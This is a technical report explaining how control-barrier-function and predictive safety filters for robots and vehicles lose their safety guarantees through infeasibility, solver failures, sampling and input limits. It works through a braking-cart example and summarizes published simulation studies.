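# How optimization-based safety layers lose their guarantees under infeasibility, local minima and timeouts

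## How the safety layer works and what its guarantee says

A safety layer, or safety filter, sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each command before the machine carries it out and, if the command would lead to danger, changes it as little as possible. The controller may be a human pilot, an ordinary control program, or a neural network trained by trial and error, and the command it proposes is called the nominal command. The safety layer does not depend on how the controller chose that command. This is its main attraction, because nobody can verify a large learned policy by inspection, but a small component with a safety proof can keep the policy's commands within safe limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed such a layer so that any reinforcement learning algorithm could run unmodified on a dangerous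 machine. They add that the same layer could overrule a student driver.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16, with a safety layer that enforced limits on g-force, altitude and permitted airspace. The limits held in every test, including those in which the pilot tried to break them. That layer uses a formula to blend the pilot's command with a prepared escape maneuver. The more common kind computes its correction by solving a new, small optimization problem at every control step. Its guarantee is a theorem that assumes each of those problems is properly solved.

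### States, inputs and a cart near a wall

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the input is what the controller can choose. For a cart on a straight track with a wall at p = 0, the state is the cart's position p, in metres from the wall, and its velocity v, which is negative when the cart moves toward the wall. The input is the acceleration a, which the motor and brakes limit to between −1 and 1. These bounds are the input limits.

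The safe set, the set of states in which the system must stay, cannot include every state with p ≥ 0, because in some of those states the cart can no longer avoid the wall. Braking at the full rate of 1, the cart takes |v| seconds to stop at an average speed of |v|/2, so it travels v²/2 metres. At p = 0.5 and v = −1, it needs 0.5 metres and comes to rest touching the wall. At p = 0.5 and v = −1.2, it needs 0.72 metres, so it will hit the wall at about 0.66 metres per second even under full braking. An action that violates no constraint now can thus still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

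A better safe set contains the states with p ≥ 0 that also satisfy p ≥ v²/2 whenever the cart moves toward the wall. From any state in this set, permitted inputs can keep the cart in the set indefinitely, though in some states only full braking works. A set with this property is control-invariant. Once the controller and the safety layer are in place, the state alone determines the input, and the resulting system is called the closed loop. A set is forward invariant for the closed loop if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there forever. Control invariance guarantees only that some controller can keep the system in the set, not that the installed one does. Papers in this field usually mean forward invariance when they call a system "safe".

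The cart is an easy case because its stopping distance has a formula. Singletary and colleagues explain that input limits generally make control-invariant sets hard to construct. The exact answer comes from a partial differential equation, and the computation needed to solve it grows very rapidly with the number of state variables. But some practical cases are nearly as simple as the cart. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that keeps a simulated car within 0.9 metres of its lane's center. The safe set applies the cart's stopping condition to sideways motion, comparing the sideways room left to the car with the distance it needs to lose its sideways speed at the largest permitted lateral acceleration.

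### The barrier-function quadratic program

In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) sort safety filters into three families. One is based on the differential equation just mentioned. The other two, control barrier functions and predictive filters, solve an optimization problem at every step.

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. It works as a gauge of remaining margin. For the cart, h = p − v²/2 when v is negative and h = p otherwise. In the 1940s Nagumo gave the basic condition for a set of this kind to be invariant: wherever h = 0, h must not be decreasing. A controller that attended to this only at the boundary would intervene late and abruptly, so the modern definition extends the condition to the whole safe set. It requires

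ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where x is the state, u the input, ḣ the rate of change of h, and α a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary the margin may shrink quickly. Near the boundary it may shrink only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−t), which never reaches zero. For h to count as a CBF, a permitted input must satisfy this condition at every state of the safe set. A function that nobody has shown to pass that test is only a candidate barrier function.

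At each control step the layer reads the current state, works out h and how each possible input would change it, and then solves

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and the input limits,

where u_nom is the nominal command. The machine receives the solution, and a moment later the layer does the same again. In many mechanical systems the input enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition is then a linear constraint on u, and with linear input limits the whole problem is a quadratic program (QP), the minimization of a quadratic cost under linear constraints. Computers solve small QPs very fast. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this type on walking robots and scale cars, running at 200 to 1,000 solves per second.

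For the cart moving toward the wall, ḣ = −|v|(1 − a). With α(h) = h the barrier condition becomes a ≥ 1 − h/|v|. Suppose the main controller insists on a = −1, full acceleration toward the wall:

| p | v | h | Accelerations that satisfy all constraints | Command after the safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 (unchanged) |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
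| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 only | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.22 | none (the condition asks for 1.18) | no answer |

The layer does not intervene at three metres, restricts the cart's motion at two, and leaves no options at half a metre. The problem in the last row is infeasible, meaning no point satisfies its constraints.

The standard theorem, which Ames and colleagues stated in 2017, is that if h is a CBF, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose inputs satisfy the barrier condition makes the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity means that the command changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem with the explicit condition that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary of the set, which the earlier version had left implicit. If the gradient did vanish there, ḣ would be zero however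 the system moved, so it would not show whether the system was leaving the set.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter dispenses with the function h. It looks for a complete plan that begins with the nominal command and ends somewhere harmless. The idea comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans over a finite horizon, applies the first input of the plan, and then plans again. In the basic version of Wabersich and Zeilinger the layer chooses N future inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} so as to

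minimize ‖u_nom − u₀‖

subject to these constraints:

- the plan starts at the current state and follows the model of the system;
- every planned state and every planned input respects its limits;
- the plan stays where the model is trustworthy;
- the last planned state lies in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

If a plan exists with u₀ equal to the nominal command, the cost is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the machine receives the input nearest to that command that can begin a safe plan. If the search fails at the next step, the machine can follow the rest of the previous plan toward the terminal set.

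For the cart, standing still in front of the wall makes a good terminal set, since zero acceleration keeps the cart there. Suppose one step lasts half a second and the cart is at p = 2 and v = −1 with a nominal command of −1. After one step of that command, the cart is at 1.375 metres and moves at −1.5, and three steps of full braking then stop it 0.25 metres from the wall. A filter with a horizon of four steps therefore accepts the command that the barrier filter in the table cut to −0.5. With a horizon of three steps, the cart cannot stop within the horizon after that command, and the closest input to the nominal command that the filter accepts is a = 0. Neither correction is physically necessary. Both α and the horizon length affect how early a layer steps in, and a cautious setting reduces performance.

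Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their full version, which allows for errors in a learned model, on a simulated pendulum. A learning algorithm had to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright using limited force, without overshooting the top by more than 5 degrees. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position in which the pendulum needs no control. With the filter, the algorithm succeeded after eight attempts totaling 30 seconds of experience and never broke the limits. Without the filter, it broke them.

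A CBF requires mathematical work before deployment, but then only one small QP has to be solved at each step. A predictive filter does not require anyone to write down the full set of safe states. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put it in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the filter certifies a state implicitly, through the existence of a solution to the optimization problem. However, the problem to be solved at each step is larger than the CBF's, and for nonlinear systems it is also a harder kind of problem.

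### What the solver does and what it reports

For a single barrier condition without input limits, the QP has a closed-form solution. With input limits or more constraints, the layer generally needs a solver, a program that starts from a guess and improves it until a stopping test succeeds. *GPU Acceleration of ADMM for Large-Scale Quadratic Programming* (2019) describes the loop used by OSQP, a widely used QP solver. The guesses converge to a solution if one exists. If the constraints contradict one another, the guesses do not converge, but the differences between successive guesses approach a proof of the contradiction.

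Such a proof is called a certificate of infeasibility. According to *OSQP* (2017), the paper on the solver, under mild conditions either a feasible point or a certificate exists, but never both. In the last row of the cart's table, the constraints are a ≤ 1 and a ≥ 1.18. Subtracting one from the other eliminates a and leaves 1.18 ≤ 1, which is false.

A QP solver can thus report that it has an answer or that no answer exists, or it can run out of iterations or time and report neither. Even a "solved" result is only accurate to within chosen tolerances. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) describes a typical stopping test, in which the solver declares success once the relative errors in the constraints, and the gap between the objective and a bound on its best possible value, are below those tolerances. Predictive filters for nonlinear systems usually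 face nonconvex problems, which can have several local minima. The solver that Jun and Joa use returns a solution that is the best in its neighborhood, but a better one may exist elsewhere.

### The guarantee and its five premises

With these pieces in place, the guarantee takes the form of a conditional argument. Suppose the system starts in the safe set or, for a predictive filter, at a state from which a safe plan exists. Suppose also that:

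1. At every state the system reaches, at least one permitted input satisfies the constraints.
2. The solver returns such an input.
3. The machine applies it in time.
4. The closed loop is well defined, and the safety condition also holds between one solve and the next.
5. The model of the system and the estimate of its state are accurate enough.

Then the system stays safe at all later times.

The guarantee requires its premises to hold at every step of a run. At 200 to 1,000 solves per second, one hour of operation depends on 720,000 to 3.6 million solutions, and near the boundary of the safe set, a single missing solution can let the system leave the set.

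The published theorems mostly address premise 1. If h is a valid CBF, the QP by definition has a solution at every state of the safe set. For the predictive filter, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove continued safety if the problem is feasible at the first step, the terminal set is suitable and the model error is sufficiently small. The theorems hardly address premises 2 and 3. In the CBF theorem, the controller u(x) is a mathematical function whose value is available as soon as x is given, but a real layer has to compute that value on a processor that also runs other tasks. This gap is easy to overlook because the same symbol stands for both the solution of the problem and whatever the program returns.

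The cart shows why premise 4 matters. Suppose the cart is at rest against the wall, at p = 0 and v = 0, and the main controller commands a = −1. When v = 0, the acceleration has no immediate effect on h, so the barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every a. The layer therefore passes the command, and the cart pushes into the wall. This does not contradict the theorem, because the resulting controller is not Lipschitz continuous. At neighboring states on the boundary, where the cart moves slowly toward the wall and can only just stop in time, the layer commands a = 1, but at the wall the command jumps to −1.

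Even a well-behaved optimization problem can produce a controller that is not locally Lipschitz. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, discuss a counterexample by Robinson in which this happens although the cost and constraints are smooth, the cost is strongly convex and the feasible set has an interior. Ames and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that once they added input limits to their QP, its Lipschitz continuity was "not currently assured". But a discontinuous controller can be harmless. Mestres and colleagues point to a class of systems whose controllers are discontinuous but whose trajectories exist and stay in the required set. Premise 4 therefore requires only a well-defined closed loop, and Lipschitz continuity is the usual way to secure it.

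The second half of premise 4 is that the input follows the state continuously. The CBF theorem assumes this, but a digital controller holds each input until the next one is ready. At p = 2 and v = −1, the barrier filter permits a = −0.5. If the controller holds that command for a full second, the cart reaches 0.75 metres with v = −1.5 and needs 1.125 metres to stop. It is then too late to stop in the distance left, even though every constraint held at the moment of the solve. A real controller would solve far more often than once a second, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider safety between time steps as well as at them.

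Model error, the concern of premise 5, is a large subject with its own remedies. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) shows that under a small persistent disturbance, a barrier function protects a somewhat larger set than the intended one, and that this set grows with the disturbance. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. But infeasibility, local minima and timeouts can all occur even with a perfect model, so this report focuses on the other four premises.

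### Safe, but not necessarily successful

The argument guarantees that the system will stay safe, but not that it will make progress. Computer scientists have distinguished these two properties since the 1970s, as Ames and colleagues recall in the 2019 survey. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A cart that stands still forever satisfies the safety guarantee. In the parking simulations of Jun and Joa, a conventional predictive filter tied to one preferred route reached a parking space in none of the 50 scenarios in which a wall blocked that side. In the episode they show in detail, it stopped near the wall. Designers who also want progress have to add it. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) does so with extra conditions that make the filtered system converge.

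The guarantee also doesn't require the solver to find the optimum. The CBF theorem covers every sufficiently regular controller whose inputs satisfy the barrier condition, and the predictive filter's argument relies only on having a safe plan. For the cart at p = 2 and v = −1, any constant acceleration between −0.5 and 1 meets the constraints at that moment. If the nominal command is −1, the optimum is −0.5 because it changes the command least. A solver that stops early at 0.2 changes the command more than necessary but still meets the constraints. Stopping at −0.7 would violate them, even though −0.7 is closer to the nominal command.

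## When no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition

For a barrier filter, premise 1 holds if h is a valid CBF, so relying on the premise requires showing that h is valid. In robotics, h often comes from geometry. For a robot near a round obstacle, a common choice is the squared distance to the obstacle's center minus the square of a safe radius. This function correctly separates positions where the robot touches the obstacle from those where it does not, but it does not account for the robot's speed or how hard it can brake.

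Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, stresses the difference between candidate barrier functions and those verified under the machine's true input limits. Without verification, the QP may have no solution at some states in the supposed safe set, and the safety theorem does not apply.

Kim argues that safety papers repeatedly skip the verification, which turns their theorems into tautologies. The premise of such a theorem is that some controller keeps the system in the safe set, and the conclusion is that the system stays in the safe set under this controller. The proof takes one line. To illustrate this, Kim places a cart with limited acceleration right at the wall, moving toward it at the speed of light. The cart is safe under the assumption, but in reality it crosses the wall at once. The standard CBF theorem does have content, because it reduces a claim about all future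 time to a condition that an engineer can check state by state. But an engineer who only assumes that the condition holds has already assumed the safe controller that the theorem was supposed to provide.

A theorem can assume feasibility as an explicit hypothesis. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) states that its QP may be infeasible and proves safety only if the QP has a solution everywhere in the region considered, so readers can see that feasibility remains to be shown. Kim objects to papers that state this hypothesis in the theorem but omit it from their claims about the robot. Kim does not count such papers, so the tutorial shows how the error works but not how common it is.

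### Limited inputs and inertia

Input limits alone can make the filter's optimization problem infeasible. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives a minimal example, the one-state system ẋ = x + u with u between −1 and 1 and the requirement x ≤ 2. At x = 2, the state grows at a rate of at least 1 under every permitted input, so it leaves the set. Requiring x ≤ 1 instead removes the problem, because u = −1 holds the state still at x = 1.

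Inertia can also prevent the input from immediately affecting the barrier condition. Suppose the cart's input u is its acceleration and the designer uses the obvious candidate h = p, the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is ḣ = v, which does not contain u. The barrier condition is then v ≥ −αp, where α is now a positive number called the gain, and no command can change whether it holds at a given moment. Control theorists say that h has relative degree two because they must differentiate it twice before the input appears.

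The usual solution is a high-order control barrier function. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2022), in *Sufficient conditions for feasibility of optimal control problems using Control Barrier Functions*, describe the construction, which treats the left side of one barrier condition as a new function to protect. For the cart the new function is

ψ = v + αp.

Its rate of change, ψ̇ = u + αv, does contain the input. Imposing a barrier condition on ψ with the same gain gives u + αv ≥ −α(v + αp), or

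u ≥ −2αv − α²p.

If the cart starts with p ≥ 0 and v + αp ≥ 0 and always obeys the barrier condition, both inequalities remain true. The states that satisfy both form the admissible set. When the nominal command keeps pushing toward the wall, the layer keeps the two sides of the barrier condition equal. The cart then moves like a critically damped spring, approaching the wall ever more slowly without crossing it.

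None of this has used the braking limit. When the cart moves toward the wall at speed |v|, the inequality demands a braking rate of 2α|v| − α²p, which increases as the cart gets closer. Within the admissible set, the smallest distance possible at that speed is p = |v|/α. Substituting it gives the worst case:

2α|v| − α|v| = α|v|.

A permitted input therefore satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the admissible set only if α times the cart's top speed is at most the braking limit. With a braking limit of 1 and a top speed of 2, α can be at most 0.5. If the cart has no top speed, no positive α works, because the admissible set contains arbitrarily fast states far from the wall. The speed limit doesn't conflict with the barrier condition, because at top speed it only rules out further acceleration toward the wall, and full braking satisfies both constraints.

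The table compares three gains for a cart approaching at speed 2, at the smallest distance the admissible set allows.

| Gain α | Distance to the wall | Braking the condition demands | Distance needed to stop under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

At α = 0.5 the filter works but requires full braking four metres from the wall, twice the distance the cart needs to stop. At α = 1 no permitted input satisfies the condition, although full braking would stop the cart just as it touches the wall. At α = 2 no permitted input satisfies the condition either, and the cart will crash.

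### Why changing the gain may not help

Kim describes the general trade-off: a steep α lets the system approach the boundary quickly but then requires more control effort than the machine has, while a shallow α makes the condition easier to satisfy but the robot overcautious. This is right for the cart, but it depends on which gain changes. If α₁ is the gain that defines ψ and α₂ is the gain in the barrier condition on ψ, the worst braking demand is α₁|v| for any value of α₂. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for linear systems with the earlier gains fixed, raising the last gain can only loosen the constraint inside the admissible set.

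The gain can also be too low. In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) construct a system whose state drifts outward in the interior of the safe set, but the input can hold it or push it back at the edges. Halving the gain in their example makes the QP infeasible in the interior, because the condition then requires the state to approach the boundary more slowly than the input can make it, even though the state never has to leave the set. They call this infeasibility representational because the set is control-invariant and only the choice of h or α is at fault. Infeasibility is intrinsic if the set is not control-invariant, in which case no function describing that set can be a valid CBF with any α.

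This distinction matters most when an engineer reacts to an infeasible problem by changing the gain. The cart at p = 0.5 and v = −1.2 will hit the wall even under full braking. With α = 1, the second-order condition requires a braking rate of at least 1.9, which no permitted input provides. With α = 5, it requires only u ≥ −0.5, so the problem is feasible again, but the layer would let the cart speed up toward the wall.

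Lin and colleagues simulated this kind of repair for a robot with inertia in a corridor, using the same second-order condition. They started with a gain of 4 and raised it to 8 when the QP first became infeasible. The QP became feasible again for a while, but the robot still left the corridor, as it did even with maximum braking from the beginning. They fixed the problem by replacing the corridor with a smaller set that reserves the stopping distance v²/(2u_max) on each side. They recommend first testing whether the set is control-invariant, and tuning h or α only if it is. However, this test may be as hard to compute as verifying the CBF itself.

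### Constraints that conflict

Barrier functions that are each valid can together make the QP infeasible. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) shows this for a robot that moves in a plane and can accelerate at a rate between −1 and 1 along each axis. In one instance of the example, the robot is heading at 1 metre per second straight into a corner a quarter of a metre away, between two walls that are each at 45 degrees to its path. To avoid either wall it must brake fully, but it must also accelerate fully to the right to avoid the left wall and fully to the left to avoid the right wall. The robot can perform either maneuver, but not both at once. Stopping in a straight line would take half a metre, so a collision is already unavoidable, even though the state is barely safe according to each barrier function.

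The same can happen with any pair of requirements. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a constraint on the state and one on the input can conflict even when each is feasible alone. Uncertainty makes conflicts more likely, because a filter that allows for unknown quantities adds margins to its constraints, which use up control effort. In *Reach-Stabilize Control*, these margins are largest at the start, before the controller has learned anything about the unknown parameters.

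Some combinations of barrier conditions provably never conflict. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, study systems in which every output, such as a position or an angle, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. They assume that there are as many inputs as outputs and that the inputs can steer each output independently. Constraints on different outputs then cannot conflict, so it remains only to check the two limits on each output. The lower limit sets a minimum for a certain combination of inputs and the upper limit sets a maximum. The maximum always exceeds the minimum by a positive gain times the distance between the two limits, so a solution always exists. However, the proof does not account for input limits, and without them the robot in the corner could also satisfy its constraints by braking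 as hard as necessary.

### Kim's simulations

Kim tested the effect of inertia on three simulated machines in a 10 by 10 metre space with ten round obstacles at random positions. The first was a single integrator, a point robot whose command is its velocity, so it can stop instantly. The second, a three-link arm commanded by joint velocities, also had no inertia. The third was a double integrator, in effect the cart in two dimensions, commanded by acceleration, which was limited to 5 metres per second squared. Each configuration ran for 100 trials, with a new solve every 0.01 seconds. For comparison, Kim also ran a naive controller whose only safety constraint was that the predicted position must be clear of obstacles one step ahead, or two steps ahead for the double integrator.

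The machines without inertia had no collisions and no infeasible problems, either with barrier gains from 1 to 5 or with the naive constraint. Kim calls such systems passively safe, because a zero command stops them wherever they are. A demonstration on one of them is therefore weak evidence that a barrier function works, and no evidence that it would work on machines that cannot stop at once. Kim considers it a common flaw for papers to state a theorem for general systems and then run the experiments on a robot modeled as a single integrator.

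On the double integrator, the naive constraint led to collisions in 87 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the top speed. Kim set both gains of the barrier filter to the same value and tested five values, from 1 to 5, at each of five top speeds. With gains of 1 and 2, there were no collisions or infeasible problems at any speed. For the higher gains, each table entry gives the percentage of collisions, followed by the percentage of infeasibility.

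| Top speed | Both gains 3 | Both gains 4 | Both gains 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 50 / 1 |
| 2 m/s | 31 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 80 / 1 |
| 3 m/s | 33 / 4 | 68 / 4 | 82 / 2 |
| 4 m/s | 32 / 6 | 63 / 5 | 77 / 2 |
| 5 m/s | 30 / 5 | 60 / 8 | 74 / 7 |

With the new braking limit, the cart's rule limits gain times top speed to 5. Fifteen of the 25 settings break it, and in twelve of those at least 30 percent of trials ended in a collision. The other three, with gain 2 and speeds from 3 to 5, had no collisions. This does not refute the rule, because it concerns the worst state in the admissible set, which 100 trials may never reach. Kim likewise warns that a collision count of zero does not validate a gain. Gains 4 and 5 at 1 metre per second are harder to reconcile with the rule, because they satisfy it and still produced collisions in 17 and 50 percent of trials. But the rule covers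 a single flat wall and a command that changes continuously, whereas these robots had to avoid ten obstacles with a command that stayed fixed for 0.01 seconds at a time.

### Why there were so many collisions and so few infeasible problems

The collision rate reaches 82 percent, but the infeasibility rate never exceeds 8 percent. With gain 3 and a top speed of 2 metres per second, 31 percent of trials ended in a collision and the infeasibility rate was zero. According to the theorem, a robot that starts in the admissible set and always obeys the barrier condition should never collide. So before each collision, either a solve failed or another of the theorem's premises did not hold. Kim correctly concludes that the tuned filter is invalid under the tested conditions but does not explain the gap between the two rates.

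Part of the explanation may be how Kim counted infeasibility. Perhaps a trial that ended in a collision counted only as a collision. Kim does not define the infeasibility rate, so this is a guess, but the results for the naive constraint point towards it. A robot driving straight at an obstacle at 1 metre per second needs 0.1 metres to stop, but the constraint covers only the next 0.02 seconds, in which the robot travels 2 centimetres. By the time the constraint takes effect, no permitted braking can satisfy it for long, so the problem should become infeasible just before impact. Yet the infeasibility rate for this controller is zero at every speed.

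Leaving the input limits out of the QP and clipping its answer afterwards can also hide infeasibility. Agrawal and Panagou compared their method with a filter of this type in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The filter's QP always had a solution, but 5.9 seconds into the run the car reached its braking limit and then left the safe set. It is unclear whether anything similar happened in Kim's simulations.

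A steep gain can also delay infeasibility. As the cart with α = 5 showed, a candidate filter may still find solutions after a collision has become unavoidable. Lin and colleagues note more generally that the problem can stay feasible for some time even though no controller can keep the system in the set. In continuous time, however, the problem must still become infeasible before the collision.

Sampling can make a filter fail without any infeasible solve. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates a linear model of a quadrotor, with a solve every millisecond and no input limits in the QP. Along a line through the safe set, the input has no immediate effect on h. On that line the filter passes every command, much as it did for the cart at rest against the wall,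 and close to it the filter permits very large ones. The nominal command was a constant −0.1, but the filtered command began to jump between −3.20 and 2.04, and the state left the safe set even though the QP had a solution throughout. A log without infeasible solves is therefore weak evidence of safety, whatever the cause in Kim's case.

Kim does suggest causes for the collisions in a second study, which put a robot without inertia among 10 to 20 moving obstacles. Stopping no longer guarantees safety there, since an obstacle can run into a robot that stands still. Kim trained two navigation policies by reinforcement learning. One used an ordinary reward and the other an additional reward derived from the barrier condition. Each policy then ran with and without a barrier QP that corrected its commands, for 500 episodes at each crowd size. With 20 obstacles, the collision rates were:

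| Policy | Without the QP | With the QP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Additional barrier reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The QP prevented more collisions than the barrier reward, but about one episode in ten still ended in one. Kim attributes this to constraints that compete when speed is limited, the 0.1 seconds between solves, and numerical tolerances. The study does not measure how much each contributed. It shows that the barrier reward only makes a policy safer on average, because nothing removes unsafe commands after training.

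### Proving feasibility at design time

The easiest way to make premise 1 true is to claim safety for fewer states. For the cart with α = 0.5 and a top speed of 2, for example, some permitted input always satisfies the barrier condition. The drawback is that the cart must stay farther from the wall than its braking requires. At a speed of 0.2 it could stop within 2 centimetres, but the filter keeps it 40 centimetres away.

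Xiao and colleagues add a constraint whose only purpose is to keep the QP feasible. They point out that the QP is myopic: it finds the best command for the present moment, and this command may lead to a state where the safety condition and the input limits contradict each other. The new constraint keeps the system away from such states. For the cart, the braking that the safety condition demands must not exceed 1, which means

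1 + 2αv + α²p ≥ 0.

The left side has relative degree one, so an ordinary barrier condition can protect it. On its boundary that condition demands a braking rate of α|v|/2, half of the earlier worst case. A gain of 1 therefore becomes usable at a top speed of 2, and the cart regains some of the space:

| Speed toward the wall | Stopping distance | Smallest permitted distance, α = 0.5 | Smallest permitted distance, α = 1 with the added constraint |
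|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The added constraint has to be compatible with all the others, and proving this is the difficult part. Xiao and colleagues note that in an earlier cruise-control design, an extra constraint on the minimum braking distance could itself conflict with the limits on the car's driving force. Their own method assumes that different safety requirements do not contradict one another. Liu, Xiao and Belta consider the original conditions too dependent on the particular system, so *Feasibility-Guaranteed Safety-Critical Control with Applications to Heterogeneous Platoons* (2023) extends the approach with an auxiliary variable. They still assume that the effect of each input on the safety condition never changes sign, or that one can divide the run into periods in which it does not. They also assume that the problem is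 solvable at all, so the method gives no guarantee for a vehicle that starts too close to a tree.

Agrawal and Panagou construct input-constrained barrier functions, which account for the input limits. They start from a function h that fails the CBF test and define a new function, the smallest value that ḣ + α(h) can take under any permitted input. Where the new function is nonnegative, even the worst permitted command satisfies the original barrier condition. The controller must then keep the new function nonnegative, and if the input limits prevent this too, the designer repeats the step on the new function. The states where all the functions are nonnegative form an inner safe set. High-order CBFs are a special case, in which the first few steps do not involve the input.

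In Agrawal and Panagou's cruise-control example, a car had to keep a distance of at least 1.8 times its speed and could brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Two repetitions were enough to produce a filter that kept the car safe by starting to brake at 2.9 seconds. The comparison filter started at 5.0 seconds and did not keep it safe. But Agrawal and Panagou chose the number of repetitions and the functions α by hand. To check the result, they searched the inner safe set for the state with the least room to satisfy the condition. That search is generally a nonconvex problem, like the one a predictive filter solves, so a standard solver may miss the worst state.

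To handle several barriers at once, Breeden and Panagou design each one for a weaker machine than the real one, so that the combined requirements stay within the true limits. If the input can be any vector of length up to 1 and two barriers require perpendicular inputs, each can be designed to use up to about 71 percent of the full length. This works directly only if the barriers never require opposing inputs. Otherwise, an iterative algorithm has to remove the remaining bad states. Both steps generally leave a safe set smaller than the largest possible one.

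For linear systems with linear safety constraints, feasibility can be checked exactly. Mousavi and colleagues group the constraints that act on the inputs in the same direction. Each group reduces to a lower and an upper bound on one number, and the QP is feasible if these intervals overlap with what the actuators can deliver. A linear program can confirm this for a whole region and choose suitable final gains. In their example, a double integrator with five constraints and an input limit of 2, the original gains admitted a state that required an input of at least 2.6. The redesign halved one gain in two of the constraints, which made the admissible set smaller, and any common final gain of at least 7/19 then ensured feasibility. The method also identifies conflicts that no choice of final gain can remove. It does not extend to general nonlinear systems. The limits held when they tried their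 filter on a nonlinear aircraft simulation, but they presented this as an empirical test, and the proof covers only the linear model in continuous time.

*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) also accounts for disturbances and model errors in machines where several barriers share one input. The test case is a two-wheeled balancing robot, whose single torque command has to limit both its position and its tilt. A certificate computed in advance compares the torque the barriers could require with the torque available. In a stress test with 16 combinations of model error and a torque limit of 1.18 newton-metres, the filter always had a safe torque available, but the range of safe torques narrowed to 0.007 newton-metres. The guarantee does not cover measurement noise or the time between solves.

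For many nonlinear machines, no such proof is available. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) uses a prepared backup controller instead, citing the difficulty of finding a valid CBF under input limits. Other designers relax the barrier condition so that the QP always returns an input.

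## When a plan exists now but not at the next step

For a barrier filter, verifying premise 1 means checking each state of the safe set. For a predictive filter, it means showing that if a plan exists at one step, a plan also exists at the next. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. A filter that lacks it can accept a series of commands, each backed by a valid plan, and still bring the machine to a state from which no plan exists.

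### A cart that plans half a second ahead

Suppose the cart's filter solves a new problem every 0.1 seconds and plans five steps, or half a second, ahead. Its plans must respect the input limits and keep p ≥ 0, but they may end in any state. The cart is at p = 2 and moves toward the wall at v = −2.5. It needs 3.125 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. Yet the problem is still feasible, because even if the cart accelerated toward the wall at the input limit, it would be 0.625 metres away at the end of the horizon.

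The table follows the cart as it brakes fully from the start.

| Time (s) | Position | Velocity | Distance needed to stop | Best possible position 0.5 s later | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2.5 | 3.125 | 0.875 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1.295 | −2.2 | 2.42 | 0.32 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −2 | 2 | 0 | yes, barely |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | −1.9 | 1.805 | −0.145 | no |

The cart hits the wall after 1.0 second at a speed of 1.5. The solver finds a plan at every step up to 0.5 seconds and first reports infeasibility at the next step, when the collision can no longer be avoided. A better solver would give no earlier warning, because each earlier problem had a solution.

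Full braking is also the best case, and nothing in this filter favours it. If the main controller commands a = −1, the filter passes the command unchanged at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. At 0.3 seconds no plan exists, and even if the cart then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 2.3 metres per second.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the same failure in robots that steer around obstacles. The unavoidable collision lies beyond the planning horizon, so the problem becomes infeasible only after the robot can no longer recover. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) works through a similar braking-cart example and concludes that "replanning cannot create braking authority."

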